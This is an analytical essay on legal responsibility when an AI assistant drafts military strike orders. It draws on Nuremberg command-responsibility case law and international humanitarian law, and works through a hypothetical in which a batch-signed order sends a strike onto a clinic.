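According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), generals testified that they sometimes didn't know of orders issued under their authority, while staff officers argued that a commander alone answered for what others did in his name. The tribunal accepted neither defense. It held that a staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of a military order, or personally sees to its distribution, commits a crime. Several staff officers had testified that they softened their superiors' instructions, and the judges reasoned that anyone with that power could also use it for other ends.

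Chiefs of staff signed most orders "for" or "by order" of a commanding general who frequently had not seen them. The tribunal still presumed that the orders expressed the general's will unless he repudiated them. American military law has a similar rule. In *United States v. Marsh* (1953), a private did not report for shipment overseas as ordered, and a court-martial convicted him of disobeying the captain who had signed the order. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the captain had signed "by command of" a general, so the private had disobeyed the general.

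These rules settle whose order it is, but guilt is a separate question. The Nuremberg judges accepted that a high commander can't follow every detail and may assume that "responsible subordinates" will carry out their work legally. To convict him, they required either an act traceable to him or a failure of supervision so bad that it amounted to acquiescence. The chief prosecutor, Telford Taylor, had argued for strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of personal fault, but Parks (1973) notes in *Command Responsibility for War Crimes* that the argument failed.

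Chiefs of staff had a narrower responsibility. A commentary in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) concludes that only positive acts could make one guilty, since he had no command authority to neglect. The tribunal's findings on Otto Woehler, chief of staff of the German 11th Army, show how much depended on the paperwork:

| Order | Woehler's connection | Liable? |
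|---|---|---|
| The Commissar Order, to kill captured Soviet political officers | He knew of it, but nothing proved that he passed it on | No |
| An order on prisoners of war | An officer under him issued it, but that officer also answered to the commander | No |
| An order of September 5, 1941, to shoot civilians "sufficiently suspect" of spying, sabotage or partisan activity | He signed it | Yes |

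Woehler said that the September order was not meant the way it was worded. The judges didn't believe him, and added that if the wording was a mistake, it was a chief of staff's job to correct it. A court could likewise tell an officer who signs a badly worded AI draft that correcting it was the officer's job.

Another American tribunal had acquitted two chiefs of staff, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner, in the Hostage case earlier in 1948. *Law Reports Vol 8* quotes its finding that Foertsch certainly knew of unlawful acts, but that this was not a crime unless he had ordered them, abetted them or taken a consenting part in them. The defense had compared a chief of staff to a court clerk, who has no duty to check whether the judge's sentence is right (Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948)). The commentary in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial*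 (1949) concludes that the tribunal would not hold a chief of staff liable for a commander's orders if he had approved only their form.

The two judgments are hard to reconcile, because the first tribunal acquitted men whose duties had included preparing and distributing criminal orders. The High Command judges called the earlier findings sound but limited them to the facts of that case. The difference seems to be how much an officer contributed to an order's content. The judges convicted Rudolf Lehmann, a military lawyer who couldn't command troops but was "the major craftsman" of one criminal decree.

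The comparison with a clerk works only if a judge has already decided the sentence. An officer who checks only the format and addressees of an AI draft may be approving an order whose substance nobody has decided.

### Separate grounds of liability

Modern law treats ordering a crime, failing to stop one, and attacking without enough care as different wrongs. The most important treaties are Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds to the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court. The United States has ratified neither, so an American officer would normally face American military law, but the country accepts that customary law imposes many of the same duties.

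| Ground | Whom it covers | What a court or inquiry must find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering or assisting a crime | Anyone who takes part, including drafters | The person acted with a guilty mind, usually intent or knowledge |
| Failing to prevent or punish a crime (Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87; Rome Statute, Article 28) | Commanders and other superiors | Subordinates committed a crime, the superior knew or had sufficient warning, and the superior did not take the steps available |
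| Failing to take precautions (Protocol I, Article 57) | Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack | The person left out a feasible check, such as verifying the target |

Legal standards differ on how much warning makes a superior responsible. Under Article 86, the superior must have had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also covers a military commander who "should have known". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the *Blaškić* case, in which appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard under that tribunal's own statute. They required that a commander have information pointing to actual offenses, and held that knowing of some risk, "however low", was not enough.

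The duty to take precautions is the easiest of the three to breach. A breach is not automatically a war crime, but it can lead to discipline for the officer and legal responsibility for the state. Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only higher levels of command. A roundtable paper from the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, rejects that reading and places the duty on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act, which can include soldiers on the ground. The word "plan" in the duty covers the captain who picks a target as well as the major who signs the order. When an assistant picks the target instead of the captain, one fewer person has checked it under that duty.

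### One strike order among forty-one

Suppose an assistant at a division headquarters drafts 41 strike orders overnight, and at 0340 a major signs them all for the commander. Order 27 is for a rocket strike on an enemy vehicle workshop, but the workshop closed in the spring and the building is now a clinic. The strike kills nine patients. A patrol had reported the change six weeks earlier. The assistant retrieved that report along with thirty others, but wrote "workshop, active" based on an older and longer one. The major spent 20 minutes on the batch, or about 29 seconds per order.

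Nothing in the draft order looks unlawful, since an army may destroy an enemy workshop. The High Command tribunal was lenient with field commanders who passed on orders that were not criminal on their face, but those orders came from superiors, and a commander could presume that someone had checked their legality. The major cannot rely on that presumption, because software wrote this draft.

If a captain had written order 27 after reading the patrol's report, the captain might be guilty of deliberately attacking civilians, though the major who trusted the captain probably would not be. A captain who had overlooked the report might face discipline for careless work. Instead, the report went through the assistant's model and no person read it, so nobody had the knowledge that would make the attack a deliberate crime, even though the information was in the headquarters.

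The major decided on the attack and so had a duty to take precautions. Half a minute is too short to verify a target, and the patrol's report was available, so disciplinary action seems likely. A war crimes conviction would be much harder to get because the major believed the building was a workshop.

That belief is a weaker defense if the major knew the assistant's error rate. Suppose earlier checks had found 1% of its targets were out of date, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one bad target in a batch of 41 is then 1 − 0.99⁴¹, or about 34%. Over thirty such nights, the division should expect about 12 bad strikes. The major would be nearly certain that some orders were wrong but wouldn't know which. *Blaškić* concerned a superior's failure to prevent other people's crimes, and its remark about low risks doesn't settle a case like this one.

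The officer supervising the assistant might bear more of the blame than the officer who signed the order. If the supervisor told the assistant to ignore patrol reports more than a month old, that instruction did more to cause the strike than the signature did, and the supervisor was arguably planning the attack. A supervisor who only kept the software running would be in a position closer to Foertsch's.

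Another officer had approved the assistant's permissions months earlier, including the signing of orders in batches of any size. Malik and colleagues point out that such a delay between authorization and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system later did. But in one High Command ruling, the judges held commanders responsible for passing on, without added safeguards, an order whose terms would let others apply it illegally. A permission that sets no limit on the age of target information has a similar defect, though the comparison is loose because the wartime order let officers have suspects shot.

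The commander's liability depends on which reports reached headquarters. The Nuremberg judges would not let generals plead ignorance of reports addressed to them, writing of one that "It was his business to know". If a weekly report gave the 1% error rate, the commander should have acted on it. The judges also faulted generals who didn't ask for more information when a report was plainly inadequate, so an assistant's one-line summary might not protect a commander for long. But Articles 86 and 28 concern crimes by subordinates. If the major committed no crime, and software can't commit one, the commander may have had no crime to prevent.

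The developer is outside the chain of command. Lehmann's conviction shows that a person can be guilty without command authority, but he knew what his orders were for. A company that sold a general drafting tool would ordinarily face questions about its contract or civil liability. Its position would be worse if it had hidden a fault it knew could put civilians on target lists.

The state is the party least able to avoid responsibility. Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried it out. The state would therefore be responsible for any breach of the law in the strike on the clinic, even if courts acquitted every officer.

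### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call cases like this a responsibility gap, an idea that Drinkall traces to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The argument's premise is that people are to blame only for what they knew about and could control. A learning system can produce results that its makers didn't foresee and its users couldn't predict. If nobody knew about or could control such a result, nobody is to blame for it, even though people built and used the system.

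BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* adds that the signature can be misleading. It compares a language-model agent to a police officer who chooses which evidence a prosecutor sees. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith, but the police officer drove the outcome. On this view, the human who approves a strike after seeing only what the agent selected is "window dressing". The comparison fits order 27 well, except that a court could question the police officer about the missing evidence, which it could not do with the agent.

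The reply is that a commander's responsibility already covers these cases. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly proposes that AI systems help carry out a mission while the commander keeps ultimate authority over it and its outcomes.

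Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, makes the most forceful case for holding commanders responsible. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that the military should treat agents as subordinates under a human commander who owns every authority and risk. Human subordinates answer for how they use delegated authority, but an agent can't, because it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the commander who fielded the agent must answer in its place, so that nobody can use the agent's actions as an excuse.

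Nichols would try this in units of ten people, each including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the models, and would exclude lethal force from the trials for now. The practical evidence is slight. At home, Nichols runs dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, and concedes that this experience doesn't carry over to combat.

The proposal is sound as a rule about who should lose a command, and armies have long worked this way. Parks recounts that a court-martial convicted Abraham Lincoln, then a militia captain, of failing to control his men after some of them got into the officers' whiskey, and made him carry a wooden sword for two days. The conviction didn't require proof that he wanted his men to get drunk. An army could likewise relieve the division's commander over the clinic without proving a crime.

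As a rule about criminal guilt, it goes further than the Nuremberg judges would. They refused to convict commanders merely for their place in the chain of command, and promising to own the risk doesn't give a commander a guilty mind. Calling the assistant a "subordinate" could even help the defense. If a commander may assume that responsible subordinates will act legally, a lawyer will ask why that doesn't include the assistant. Nichols has a good reply, that an agent can't answer for itself and so isn't a responsible subordinate in that sense. But then the commander has to check more of the assistant's work than of a captain's, and the problem with order 27 was that there was too little time to check.

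The accountability gap is real for the most serious crimes, which require intent or knowledge, but much smaller for precautions, discipline and state responsibility. Small Wars Journal goes further and describes an accountability void, giving the example of software that mistakes a hospital for a command center. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026) reports a more careful view from the researcher Vincent Boulanin, that the law still applies but violations become much harder to trace when programmers, buyers, analysts, operators and commanders all contributed.

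### What a reasonable commander would have known

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces this standard to the Hostage case at Nuremberg, where the judges found that the destruction General Lothar Rendulic ordered was not criminal because he had acted on his judgment of the facts as he knew them. In the later *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

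An assistant changes which information counts as "available" to an officer. A paper copy of the patrol's report might have been in a cabinet two headquarters away, and few courts would blame a major for missing it at 0340. With an assistant, the major could have found the report by asking one question. Trabucco and Larsen expect advanced software to raise demands for certainty, which could make some commanders too cautious. A court would have to weigh how easy it was to find one report against how hard it was to find such reports for all 41 targets in the time available.

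Trabucco and Larsen are firmer about unreliable systems. They say a commander who has reason to doubt a system's reliability must stop using it immediately, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. Applied strictly, this rule would ban every assistant, since all of them make mistakes. It makes more sense as a duty to stop using an assistant for a task when its known errors are too frequent or too serious for the staff to catch. At 12 bad strikes a month, the division should have stopped using its assistant to draft strike orders, but it could have kept using it for fuel requests.

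### Legal review of decision-support tools

A lawyer might have spotted the problem before anyone used the assistant. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. States have not agreed whether the requirement covers software that only supports decisions.

Trabucco and Larsen discuss a test from the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who would review a decision-support system that meets four criteria:

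- It could make it harder for the state to comply with the law of war.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It gives commanders intelligence they can act on, beyond simply presenting information.
- Its intended use can contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm on the battlefield.

An assistant that drafts strike orders meets all four, while one that drafts fuel requests probably fails the last. Since the same model may do both jobs, a review should cover one particular use of the product rather than the product as a whole.

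Trabucco and Larsen reply that militaries already test new systems extensively before buying them, and that this process can deal with many of Klonowska's concerns. This is true of concerns about reliability. But if a test establishes that 1% of the targets on a list are out of date, somebody still has to decide whether the force can lawfully strike from that list and what checks it would need. Trabucco and Larsen suggest adding a legal review for non-weapon uses, which largely concedes that the existing process isn't enough. They also acknowledge that much of the buying process is closed to the public.

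Legal reviews, like test results, can go out of date. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, suggests that Australia's military require a new legal review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. It cites the American government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 as an example of a supplier changing while doctrine was still being developed. If the division's model changed nine days before the strike, the approval might have covered only the earlier system.

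### What a signer could fairly have to check

The same article in The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that a partner's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. No procedure covers this situation, so the commander makes one up. The article proposes several procedures that units could try. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. A legal officer would ask five questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI".

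Asking that question would have been most likely to save the clinic, because somebody would have had to open a source to answer it. The confidence score would have helped much less, because a system can report 94% confidence that a building is a workshop when its only evidence is an old photograph of a workshop.

The article presents these as ideas for units to test and gives no results. A fair minimum for a strike order might be that the signer can state when someone last observed the target, which source identifies it as military, and whether there is any conflicting report. Software can put all three on one screen with links to the originals. It would be unfair to require the signer to explain how the model reached its choice, because even its developers often can't.

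If these checks take two minutes per order, 41 orders take 82 minutes, and a major with 20 minutes can properly sign only ten. The headquarters then needs four more signers, more time or fewer strikes. A commander who gives one major the whole batch and a deadline of 0400 has made the checks impossible, and should bear much of the blame when the major skips them. The signer also needs the right to send the batch back. Without that right, the signature is little evidence that the major judged the orders sound, whatever it formally certifies about the message.

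Reviewers miss some faults even when they look, but a signer who made the checks and still missed the clinic would have a much better claim to have acted reasonably.

### Records that show who decided what

The Woehler findings turned on which documents survived and whose names were on them. An inquiry into order 27 would need more than the major's signature. Nichols would have each unit preserve model versions, mission orders, the tasks given to agents and every human intervention. The Cove would add a review after each AI-derived strike that records the model, its confidence and the evidence used to verify the target. For the clinic, a useful file might look like this:

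| Question | Record needed | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| What did the staff ask for? | The request and standing instructions, with names and times | "Draft orders for all active targets", 2310 |
| What information did the model receive? | A copy of every document the software retrieved | The patrol's report was 14th of 31 |
| Where did the words come from? | Each version, marked by author | The model generated "workshop, active"; nobody edited it |
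| What did the signer see? | The screen as displayed, and what the signer opened | Order 27 was open for 11 seconds; the patrol's report was never opened |
| Who allowed this? | The delegation to sign and the permission rules then in force | A colonel approved batch signing in March |
| Which system was it? | The model version, tools and settings | The supplier had replaced the model nine days earlier |

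An inquiry could use this file to ask the colonel why batches had no size limit and the major why nobody opened the reports. Without it, each officer could plausibly blame the other or the machine. The software should store the file where neither the assistant nor the officers involved can alter it.

The Cipher Brief also says software should log why it chose one course of action over another, and warns that "the algorithm made a choice" will be a weak legal defense. The warning is fair, but a model's explanations can be unreliable, so an inquiry should give more weight to the documents the model received than to its explanations.

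*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability. Accountability also requires that somebody with the power to act sees the file. After the Minab strike, Central Command kept the independent investigator's report. Malik and colleagues examined six democratic oversight bodies for a proposal that legislators be notified of autonomous cyber operations within 72 hours of authorization, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude information about particular ongoing operations. A committee could therefore be cleared to read classified material and still have no right to see the file on order 27 during the campaign.
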